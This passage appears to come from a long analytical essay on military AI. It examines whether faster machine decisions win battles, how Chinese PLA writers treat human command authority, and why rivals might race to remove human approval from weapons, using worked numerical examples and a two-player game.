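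She hedged the suggestion heavily. In 2017 the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy and probably no consensus on removing people from decisions. She thought a rapid move to full autonomy unlikely, partly because generals who are unwilling to delegate to junior officers may also be unwilling to delegate to software. The Party might also see an unpredictable program as a threat to its authority. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had just shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

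The point about ethics has since weakened. Takagi found that PLA authors in 2023 discussed the laws of war and the danger of machines killing civilians, and that some wanted to keep a person in the loop for that reason. Americans now discuss removing people from the loop just as openly, as Lacey's essay shows, so PLA writers no longer stand out for raising the possibility.

The point about command can support the opposite conclusion, that the PLA would be the slower side. In Bill Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, an analyst named Arostegui argues that American and allied forces willing to give forward systems more autonomy may have a "decisive speed advantage" over PLA units that must wait for political oversight and ethical reviews.

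Kania and Arostegui both describe a centralised army, and which of them is right may depend on whether its leaders make decisions before or during the battle. The PLA will be slow if officials must approve each strike as the battle unfolds, but headquarters can keep control without losing much time if it writes the rules beforehand and machines carry them out. That arrangement would suit commanders who distrust their subordinates, though the rules would have to cover situations that nobody at headquarters had foreseen.

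### What *PLA Daily* affirms

The Chinese military's official position is that a human commander has the final say over operations using AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) measured how often this position appeared in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim selected about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026, then counted those that stated the position explicitly.

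| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles related to AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirming articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim gives only the counts. The shares are calculated from them and assume that every affirming article also belongs to the AI group. By 2025 the newspaper was printing such an affirmation about three times a week, but most of the increase came from its publishing more articles about AI. Had the share stayed at 4.7 per cent, there would have been about 117 affirming articles in 2025, so the rise in the share accounts for only about 36 of the 108 added since 2018. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Among these, the affirmation became only slightly more common, if at all.

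The figures support Lim's claim that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the commander. They are not evidence that the other 94 per cent of AI articles favour machine command, since an article on a topic such as drone maintenance would not be expected to cover who makes command decisions.

Lim searched the full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, without having a person or a program classify each article. Phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop" counted as affirmations, but an author who predicts that people will leave the loop is likely to use the same words. Chen's 2016 article might have qualified, because he expected a singularity but still gave commanders the ultimate authority. Lim accepts that his numbers show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and cannot replace a close reading of each article.

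An official newspaper also cannot show what officers privately believe. Everything in it is authorised, so Lim treats the repeated line as evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity. The line is good evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to hear, but weaker evidence of how the PLA would program a missile battery.

The official line also does not address Chen's prediction that people would be unable to decide in time. According to Lim, *PLA Daily* justifies the commander's authority by arguing that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This is a reason why a person should decide, but it does not show that a person could do so quickly enough.

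### New Chinese texts in 2025 and 2026

*PLA Daily* also publishes essays that look well beyond current AI, such as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which appeared on 21 January 2025. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng is probably the major general of that name whom Kania describes as a leading designer of Chinese war games. Two months before it appeared, a commission that advises the US Congress had called for a programme to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The essay shows that AGI had become an acceptable subject for the PLA's main newspaper, but it does not show that the PLA was planning around AGI, just as Lacey's essay does not show that the Pentagon is.

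In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of autonomous systems and AI. The following month, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) described two new articles from the same issue of *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed that algorithms draw up the best plans and that AI automate decisions in real time. In the other, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defence Technology instead wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

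An article of 12 November 2026 by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng combines the official line with something close to Chen's prediction. It appeared in *PLA Daily* and, under the title *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly "Grasping how combat systems become intelligentized"), on China Military Online. Sheng, Liang and Song argue that passing commands down through many levels is too slow. They say headquarters should instead concentrate on writing rules of engagement, limits of authority and rules for cooperation. Large numbers of "micro-decision centres" (微决策中心) would then observe, judge and act by themselves within those rules.

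They expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and "eventually perhaps" (最终可能) outside it (人在环外). People would design the rules and act as the "final arbiters" (最终裁决者). But an arbiter outside the loop can rule on an attack only before it starts or after it ends. Like Lacey's "last order", this arrangement depends on people having thought of everything in advance.

These writers have reservations about full automation. They argue that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more it needs human rules and supervision, and they warn that one failed part could bring down a whole network before anyone isolates it. They also fear an arms race and want international red lines. One of their safeguards is to hand a decision to a person whenever the system's confidence is low. In a fast battle, this would often happen when the situation was most confusing and the person had the least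 time to understand it. The safeguard would also miss cases where the system was confident but wrong.

Lim would probably have counted this article among the affirmations if he had extended his count to November, because it insists on humanity's final control (人类的最终控制权). It also predicts that people may leave the loop. The two positions are compatible in *PLA Daily* because "final authority" can mean approving each strike or merely writing the rules that a machine applies to thousands of them.

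### Chinese doubts and Takagi's critique

PLA writers have expressed doubts about AI from the start. In September 2017 two of them called for "cool thinking" about it and pointed out that it was not all-powerful. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, shows how detailed such doubts had become by 2023. He surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily* that year and found that 132 mentioned intelligentization. Forty discussed the use of AI in military decisions, and 27 discussed unmanned weapons.

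Some authors doubted that armies could train AI properly. Machine learning often requires large amounts of labelled data, such as thousands of pictures marked "tank" or "lorry", but reconnaissance and intercepted messages arrive without labels. The enemy also plants false information, and a program that looks for correlations may learn from it. If the enemy parks wooden tanks near real headquarters, for example, the program may learn to look for headquarters beside wooden tanks, and the enemy can then mislead it by moving the tanks. Better software might reduce the need for labels, but the enemy could still plant false information.

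Other doubts concerned ChatGPT and similar language models, which predict the next word from patterns in their training text. These models were said to be unreliable in military fields missing from that text and unable to update themselves in real time. The first objection still matters in a war unlike earlier ones, but the second is dated because language models can now look up new information.

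PLA writers also warned that military operations could outpace political leaders and escalate a crisis before the leaders could stop it. This is close to the situation Chen predicted, but these writers listed it among the dangers of AI. Several added that people would remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

The same newspaper printed far bolder forecasts. Some authors expected AI to improve human decisions first, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions in combat. They thought the final stage was likely because language models had beaten most human candidates in the American bar exam and a biology competition, and so might eventually surpass most commanders too. But an exam has known answers and no opponent, so high marks are poor evidence of skill in command.

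They also argued more generally that a sufficiently large model may suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. They recalled London in the early twentieth century, when 300,000 horses covered the streets in manure until the motor car made the problem irrelevant, and suggested that new forms of war might do the same for the problems of older ones. Larger models have gained unexpected abilities, but this does not show that they will gain the one an army needs. The comparison with London also leaves out the enemy, who would try to bring the old problems back.

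Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the limits of AI but may still be overrating it. He compares its hopes for AI to those of Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who believed that bombing alone could win wars. Takagi argues that no country surrendered solely because of strategic bombing in the Second World War, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. He thinks theories in which one technology decides wars leave out the many other things that affect the outcome.

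Yet Takagi ends with a counterexample from 1940, when France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them to support infantry. Germany grouped its tanks in armoured divisions and broke through the Ardennes. Takagi warns that the PLA might find a similarly effective way to use AI. His two examples are consistent if the advantage comes from how an army organises around a technology. *PLA Daily*'s *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 1 October 2026) took much the same view, arguing that a technical lead does not automatically become fighting power. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war partly through organisation, tactics and command.

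Takagi's survey covers one official newspaper in one year, so it cannot show what the PLA is building. It does suggest that PLA writers are aware of the risks. The bold authors knew the limits of current AI but believed that future systems would overcome them.

### The purges and trust in machines

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now been removed or placed under investigation. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Xi, who chairs the commission, has no professional military background.

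Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's doubts about how well his army would fight. In Lim's account, Xi removes commanders and hopes that machines will make up for their loss. But the PLA was already excited about AI in 2016, so the purges of 2026 cannot explain where its interest came from, though they could explain why Xi would press harder for AI now. Kania had suggested that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around weaknesses in its personnel, and the purges have made one of those weaknesses worse.

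Some recent writing would suit a leadership short of experienced generals. In a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November 2026, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, Zhang and Meng (2026) discussed how intelligentized war changes the way commanders think. They proposed that people handle questions of quality while machines handle quantities. They wrote that the art of command need no longer depend on the insight of a few gifted officers, because a system can store and refine the experience of past wars and exercises. The advantage would go to the side with the better system, and no longer to the side with richer experience (不再是谁的经验更丰富).

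Zhang and Meng do not mention the purges, and PLA writers had long hoped that AI would make up for human limits, so their article is not evidence that the purges changed official thinking. But it is in some tension with the line that Lim counted, because the practical case for leaving the final decision to a commander weakens as his experience matters less.

Distrust of officers could also make Xi more cautious about AI. A machine cannot join a faction, but officers choose its data, write its rules and report whether it works. If they exaggerate the results of exercises to please their superiors, a program trained on those results will reproduce the exaggeration with no sign that anything is wrong. Lim included fabricated data among the themes he searched for in *PLA Daily*.

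Removing experienced commanders also makes the machine's advice harder to check. Zhang and Meng imagine a program that advises the exact opposite of what the commander's intuition suggests, and they expect the exchange to produce new ideas. A general who has run large operations may see that the program's plan assumes a port can unload twice as many ships as it can, but a newly promoted political loyalist may not know enough to object and may approve the plan, even though he formally holds final authority.

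## When a faster decision wins a fight and when it does not

Predictions of hyperwar and of a battlefield singularity rest on the premise that, other things being equal, the side that decides faster wins. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, Annett expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive in military competition as a whole. A US government commission on AI warned that AI would shrink decision times "from minutes to seconds". Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, quotes that warning but calls the commission's broader claims about AI "more faith-based than demonstrable".

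The premise that the faster decision wins holds for some military tasks but not others. Whether it holds depends largely on how long a person takes to decide compared with the time available, and on whether that person would have changed the machine's decision.

### Deadlines shorter than a human reaction

The case for speed is strongest in missile defence. *Miért akar minden hadsereg MI-t* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet on why armies want AI, notes that an approaching missile leaves no time for people to confer. To stop the missile, the defence has to react automatically.

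Air combat can be nearly as fast. The same article describes a US Navy test in December 2025 in which two self-flying jets fought off attacks in a simulated battle. People had set the task and the rules beforehand, and an operator watched only for safety. According to the newspaper, human reactions would have been too slow. The test as described included no human pilots for comparison, so it shows that machines could do the job but not how much worse people would have done.

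An article in War on the Rocks, an American military affairs journal, cites electronic and cyber warfare as further reasons operations need fast, coordinated action. In electronic warfare, a jammer has to transmit on the frequency the enemy's radar is using. If the radar changes frequency every few thousandths of a second, an operator tuning the jammer by hand is too slow to follow it.

In cyber defence, hostile software may spread to the next computer before an analyst has finished reading the first alert. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, accepts that analysts' tools are good and still improving, but argues that better tools cannot solve this problem because the response runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in cyber defence than in missile defence, since a program that wrongly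 cuts off a healthy computer can usually reconnect it.

A deadline may be too short for a person to do a job, but that does not show that a program can do it. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued for automation because decisions had to be made quickly. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the project's panel on computing because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Programmers would have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them when it attacked. No one could test the system realistically before a war. Ordinary military software became reliable because people fixed it in the field, sometimes by flying programmers out to a ship by helicopter, but a war lasting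 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

Parnas's objection is most serious for a huge system that must work the first time. It is weaker for a gun like the Phalanx, because the gun does one narrow job and a crew can test it against practice targets.

### The bottleneck calculation

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher. Sensors take 20 minutes to find and confirm it, a person takes 10 minutes to decide whether to fire, the order takes 5 minutes to reach the firing unit, and the weapon flies for 25 minutes. Removing the person would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50.

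Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If one stage takes a fraction *p* of the total time, speeding up that stage can never make the whole process more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Here *p* is one-sixth, so even an instant decision makes the strike only 1.2 times faster. Halving the time spent on sensing would also save 10 minutes, with a person still making the decision.

Those 10 minutes matter only if the launcher drives away between 50 and 60 minutes after it appears. If launchers stay for 40 to 140 minutes, with every length of stay equally likely, the army catches 80 per cent of them with a person deciding and 90 per cent without one.

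In the other example, a ship must launch an interceptor within 30 seconds of a missile coming into radar range. Detection takes 8 seconds and the launch takes 6, which leaves 16 for the decision. A person who needs 20 seconds to decide will always be too late. Automating the decision saves only 20 seconds here, compared with 10 minutes in the strike on the launcher, but it allows the ship to launch in time.

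A radar with longer range could also save the ship without removing the person. The ship needs four more seconds, and a missile at the speed of sound covers about 0.85 miles in that time. Detecting the missile that much farther out would give the person just enough time. Against a missile five times as fast, the radar would need more than four extra miles of range.

Supporters of automation have a good reply to the strike example, which is that the other stages will get shorter. If better software cuts sensing to 2 minutes and a much faster weapon cuts the flight to 5, the same 10-minute decision becomes the longest stage.

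| Stage | Original chain | No human decision | Faster sensing and weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 20 min | 20 min | 2 min |
| Human decision | 10 min | 0 min | 10 min |
| Transmission | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Weapon flight | 25 min | 25 min | 5 min |
| Total | 60 min | 50 min | 22 min |
| Human share of total | 17% | 0% | 45% |

A person who costs little time today could therefore become the main source of delay without getting any slower.

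The calculation also simplifies by treating the decision as a separate block of time. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) describes decisions as the output of a process rather than single moments. People spend some of the 20 minutes of sensing studying pictures, so automation could save more time than the table shows. But if software chooses which pictures the officer sees, it shapes his decision before his 10 minutes begin.

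### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, question the common claim that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up combat. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, whether by recognising a blurred shape as a tank or forecasting the enemy's next move. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In Lindsay's later example, a program can give the chance of rain but cannot decide whether to carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet.

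The same distinction applies to an air defence crew whose program estimates a probability *p* that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Let *L* be the harm from letting a hostile aircraft through and *A* the harm from shooting down an innocent one. Firing is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *L*). If shooting down an airliner is four times as bad as letting an attacker through, the crew should fire when *p* is above 80 per cent. If it is 20 times as bad, *p* should be above about 95 per cent. At an estimate of 90 per cent, the crew should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. A faster computer produces the estimate sooner, but it does not supply the ratio of *A* to *L*.

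A person can set that ratio before the fight. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one human judgment can govern many machine decisions if people can define the conditions precisely enough in advance. War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes a system that acts without a human decision once its confidence in a prediction crosses a preset threshold. The aim is to predict better than the enemy, rather than to go through Boyd's loop faster. In the missile example, the person would no longer have to decide within the 16 seconds, but the system would still use the ratio he had set. But a threshold of 80 per cent that suited the first night of a war could be dangerously low on the day after a ceasefire, when airliners are flying again.

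In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and administration. Where goals are clear but data are poor, they expect targeting errors. They want people to work with machines on intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, and they leave strategy and command mainly to people. They also expect a sensible enemy to poison the data or change the problem. For example, a force trained to find tanks in open country may face fighters who have left their tanks behind and moved into a city. They conclude that wars fought with AI will probably bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy.

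Lindsay adds that machine learning works best when the pattern it learns does not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, tactics will change faster and the training data will go out of date sooner. He joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. He acknowledged that armies already used automated sensors and self-guided munitions, but said they succeed because they solve stable, well-defined problems. He therefore questions how far automation can spread beyond such problems. But AI has improved a great deal since he wrote. His point about judgment has held up better, because even if a capable program could guess what its commander would want, it would still be guessing at someone else's preferences.

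### Whether software can reason like a commander

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a broader objection, which covers tactical command as well as strategy. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, but war requires abduction. Induction draws a general rule from many cases. A program trained on a thousand examples of lorry convoys driving to the front predicts that the next convoy is going there too. Abduction looks for an explanation of something odd. If the convoy has stopped in a wood with its engines running, a commander might guess that the bridge ahead is down. Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power will turn one kind of reasoning into the other, so if they are right, faster software would only produce unsuitable answers sooner.

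The biggest obstacle they identify is undecidability: for some problems, no procedure can always find the answer. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can reproduce any computation, so no program can work out the winner of every possible game. War is at least as complicated, but undecidability limits human generals too, and a general does not need a perfect solution to beat an opponent who also lacks one.

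Hunter and Bowen submitted their article in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Armies now use AI to draft plans and suggest explanations as well as to classify images. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a study for the US Army War College, contradicts Hunter and Bowen by claiming that AI is particularly valuable for abductive reasoning. In Pfaff's opening example, a program detects that a group of armoured vehicles is too spread out for defence but too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. The program then searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation.

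But in this example the soldiers do the abductive reasoning, while the program spots the oddity and gathers evidence. Elsewhere Pfaff writes that AI can generate candidate explanations itself, and a language model can produce a list of them. Exercises could show whether those explanations are any good, and Hunter and Bowen's distinction between kinds of logic does not settle that in advance.

Pfaff sees a different difficulty in checking the results. A person can check whether a program has correctly labeled a tank by looking at the picture, but nobody can tell whether a plan will work by looking at it. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. If a program drafts a plan in one minute but a staff needs six hours to check that the bridges will carry the tanks and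 the fuel will arrive, planning still takes just over six hours.

The War on the Rocks article argues that AI should shape operational and strategic decisions, though it acknowledges that humans often cannot understand the system's most decisive recommendations. A staff could not properly check such a plan, whether it had six hours or six days. It would have to trust the program or reject the plan, and only trusting the program would preserve the gain in speed.

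Pfaff concludes that an army gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, which is different from deciding faster. To adapt, an army has to know what its last action achieved. A headquarters that issues a new plan every ten minutes but learns the results of its strikes every six hours has at most four chances a day to learn from them, and it writes the plans in between without any new results.

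### Speed as a military virtue

Critics of Boyd disagree about whether he or his readers are at fault. Johnson reports that James Hasik and Jim Storr saw little use for the OODA loop outside tactical fights such as air combat. They thought it offered little in a nuclear crisis, a civil war or an insurgency. Others call it unoriginal, or pseudoscience that invokes thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. Frans Osinga replies that such critics mistake a helpful analogy for a tested theory. Johnson distinguishes the "simple" loop of four equal steps from Boyd's fuller version, which is built around orientation. Neither the critics nor the defenders support a general rule that the side with the shorter loop wins.

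*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO air power centre, points out that acting at the moment of greatest advantage may be better than acting first. For example, soldiers lying in ambush who fire at the first scout decide faster than those who wait for the main column, but they waste the ambush. The article also questions whether a model of two fighter pilots can describe an organisation in which hundreds of people run loops at different speeds and depend on one another's results.

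*The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* makes a broader, philosophical case against the race in AI. In it, Owen, a former British intelligence officer, draws on Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed who argued almost 50 years ago that power belongs to whoever can move fastest from identifying a target to destroying it. Owen thinks people cannot yet predict the risks of new technologies and should slow their development. His argument is about how quickly societies should build such machines, so it would not help a ship's crew with 16 seconds to stop a missile.

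### Fast decisions on bad information

Acting quickly on wrong information does harm, and extending the launcher example shows how much it might do. Suppose sensors report 100 launchers, of which 80 are real and 20 are civilian lorries. Each stays for 40 to 140 minutes, as before. A person who spends 10 minutes on each report recognises three-quarters of the lorries and never mistakes a launcher for a lorry.

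| | Person decides | No human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers hit | 64 | 72 |
| Lorries hit | 4 | 18 |

Automation destroys 8 more launchers and 14 more lorries. A commander might accept that if each launcher is about to fire at a city, but might not in a limited war beside a neutral town. The choice again depends on judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The result would change if the person were worse at spotting lorries or the software were better.

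The enemy can also cause more of these errors. If it learns that a force fires without double-checking its targets, it can use up that force's missiles with cheap dummy launchers. The JAPCC article warns that emphasizing rapid action can worsen the effects of compromised intelligence.

AI also introduces its own errors, including misclassification and fabricated outputs (Mackiewicz 2026, *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*). An invented report may take longer to catch than a misread picture, because an officer can recheck the picture but has to discover that the report doesn't exist. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

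A good record in training is only partly reassuring. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer tries to reach troops who can confirm an AI system's warning, but jamming has cut her off. A colleague remarks that the system was almost always right in training. But nothing like this has happened before. Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted whether the 2020 dogfight contest, which Husain cited, was good evidence, because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complex ones.

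Time pressure can also come from outside the decision. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building, and everyone's attention narrows to it. The crew could use the time the system saved to look for alternatives, but they may not.

### Supplies and politics

Many of the limits on an army have little to do with how fast anyone decides. If a brigade's guns can fire 1,000 shells a day but its lorries deliver only 600, a program that picks targets twice as fast will not let the brigade fire more. It might still help by choosing better targets for the 600 shells or finding the lorries a better route.

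Political decisions take even longer. Lindsay observes that military services disagree about doctrine, political factions about war aims, and interest groups about which targets are legitimate. Software can quickly give each group an answer without bringing them closer to agreement. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to exploit this by attacking the cohesion of alliances and societies, which would make wars longer.

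*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, from the Marine Corps University, retells an apocryphal story from the Vietnam War. Analysts fed all their data into a computer, asked it when the United States would win and went home for the weekend. On Monday they found a card that read, "You won in 1965," a wrong answer that a faster computer would only have given them sooner.

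### Volume without faster reactions

AI can still be useful in the slower parts of war, where it can increase the number of decisions made. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report which found that, with AI, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do fire-support work that had needed far more people during the Iraq War. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe AI as central to the recent American operations against Iran.

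Hunter and Bowen also argue, in the Angry Planet podcast episode *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, that killing more does not mean winning more. Volume also runs into the same limits as speed. Once an army has fired all 200 of its missiles, moving faster down a list of 1,000 targets gains it nothing. The longer list is valuable if it lets the army choose the best 200 targets, which depends on whether the ranking is right.

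### Tasks compared

Whether a decision is strategic or tactical is only a rough guide to how quickly it must be made. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of the research, associates strategic decisions with long-term goals and tactical ones with shorter time horizons. But soldiers can wait hours to spring an ambush, while a president who receives warning of a nuclear attack may have minutes to decide how to respond.

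| Task | Value of a faster decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile close to its target | Decisive | A person may need longer than the time left after detection and launch |
| Jamming a radar that changes frequency | Decisive | A late response jams a frequency the radar has left |
| Cutting off an infected computer | Decisive | The attack spreads during the delay, and staff can reverse a mistake |
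| Striking a mobile launcher | Useful | It helps if the launcher would have left during the minutes saved |
| Sorting reports and ranking targets | Useful | Staff can cover more, but weapons and checking set a limit |
| Drafting the next day's plan | Useful | Staff can compare more options, but must still check them |
| Springing an ambush | Unimportant | The right moment matters more than the earliest |
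| Moving fuel and ammunition | Mostly unimportant | Vehicles, roads and ports set the pace |
| Agreeing on war aims or peace terms | Unimportant | Governments and allies have to settle their differences |

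## Why rivals might give up human control they would rather keep

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes how a government that fears a faster rival could hand decisions to machines, even if it believes people make those decisions better in most of war. If he is right, hyperwar could arrive even though nobody wanted it.

### The argument and its premises

Scharre thinks that, given the limits of AI in 2021, people and machines working together made the best decisions. But machines alone are faster, so a force that removes people from a task gives up some decision quality for a shorter reaction time.

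He then assumes that this exchange can be worthwhile in combat. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, he describes a "gunslinger advantage" and expects militaries to automate wherever shooting a split second earlier makes a force much more likely to survive.

Measures that make one state safer often make others less safe, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Suppose country A buys drones that return fire in half a second, without waiting for an operator. Country B's drones, which do wait, are now in more danger, even if A only wanted to defend itself. B can restore its position by letting its drones fire without an operator too. A then loses its advantage, and both countries have less control over their drones than they started with.

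Finally, Scharre points out that nobody can order states to stop. Financial regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but countries would have to agree on any such pause themselves.

In May 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked how the United States would respond if rivals "go to Terminators" that decide faster, "even if they're bad". About a month earlier he had said that the United States would let machines decide only in fields too fast for human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, take Work to mean that machines will "inexorably" receive the authority to kill. The remarks they quote are more tentative, since he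 also said that the Pentagon had not fully figured the matter out.

The weakest premise is the one implied by Work's phrase "even if they're bad", that a fast, bad decision beats a slow, good one. This is true only where being late is worse than being wrong, as in missile defence. If a rival automates target selection badly, the best response may be to keep one's own officers choosing targets and let the rival waste its ammunition. However, leaders who mistakenly believe that speed decides everything could still start the same race.

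Altmann and Sauer add that even a very quick operator may be too slow, because a remotely controlled drone has to send back data and wait for a command. This can take a few seconds, on top of the time the operator needs to think. A drone that decides on board avoids this delay and has no radio link for the enemy to jam. They also expect any lead in autonomous weapons to be short, because autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can steal or copy, and many of the parts are commercial. For example, the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

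Joining a race of this kind can make sense. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that making a rival less secure can deter it, and that arming is sometimes rational even if the rival will follow. The race is a mistake only if it leaves both sides worse off than if neither had armed. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered while neither side gained a significant military advantage.

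### An arms race without a rise in spending

Despite these fears, Scharre denies that countries are in an "AI arms race". He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which an arms race is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by their competition. Military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget takes about 16 years to double at 4.5 per cent and less than four at 20 per cent.

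Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Wallace's test concerns growth rather than share, but even if AI spending had doubled in a year, this would have increased the total budget by less than 1 per cent. Scharre's conclusion was therefore sound for 2020, although the estimate does not cover later years.

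Countries can compete on speed without spending more. Two rivals could hold their budgets flat for a decade while each cut the time for human approval from ten minutes to zero. Removing the operator might even save money. This would not qualify as an arms race under Wallace's test, even though both countries would have given up human control of their weapons.

Scharre therefore borrows a broader meaning of "arms race" from biology. When predators become faster, only the faster prey survive to breed, and this favours still faster predators. After many generations both run faster, but the predators may catch no more prey than before. He calls the military equivalent an "arms race in speed". Rivals in such a race can give up human control without gaining an advantage, just as rivals in an ordinary arms race can spend money without gaining one.

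### A two-player game

A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Two rivals each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or to automate. If both keep it, each gets 0. If only one automates, it gains a military advantage *v* but loses *k* by giving up control, so it gets *v* − *k*, and the other side gets −*l*. If both automate, the advantage cancels out and each gets −*K*, which covers the loss of control and the added danger that the two automated forces will trigger attacks by each other.

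In both versions below, *v* is 4 and *l* is 6. Only the harm from losing control changes. The numbers are invented and have no unit, so only their relative size matters.

| This side | Rival | Payoff to this side | Low cost (*k* = 1, *K* = 3) | High cost (*k* = 5, *K* = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automates | Keeps approval | *v* − *k* | 3 | −1 |
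| Keeps approval | Automates | −*l* | −6 | −6 |
| Automates | Automates | −*K* | −3 | −5.5 |

In the low-cost version, each side does better by automating, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps human approval, automating yields 3 instead of 0. If the rival automates, automating yields −3 instead of −6. Both sides therefore automate and get −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Scharre fears.

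In the high-cost version, a side that automates alone gets a payoff of −1, so it will show restraint if it expects its rival to do the same. But if the rival automates, a side gets −5.5 by automating too, slightly better than the −6 it gets by showing restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival automates. Keeping human approval then has an expected value of −6*p*. Automating has an expected value of −1 × (1 − *p*) − 5.5*p*, or −1 − 4.5*p*. Automating is better when 1.5*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A side should therefore keep human approval if it puts the chance at 50 per cent, but automate if it puts the chance at 80 per cent.

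If *K* rose to 7 in the high-cost version, two automated forces would be so dangerous together that a side would do better to stay behind, at −6, than to follow its rival. Neither side would then automate, even if it were certain that the other would. Rivalry therefore forces a side to give up control only when falling behind seems worse than joining a race that both sides will regret.

### Fear, secrecy and verification

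Fear can change the outcome by raising a government's estimate of *p* or by raising *l*, the loss it expects if it falls behind. Suppose that leaders in the high-cost version come to believe they would lose 10 instead of 6 by being the slower side. Although the weapons are unchanged, they will then automate if they see more than an 18 per cent chance that the rival will, compared with 67 per cent before.

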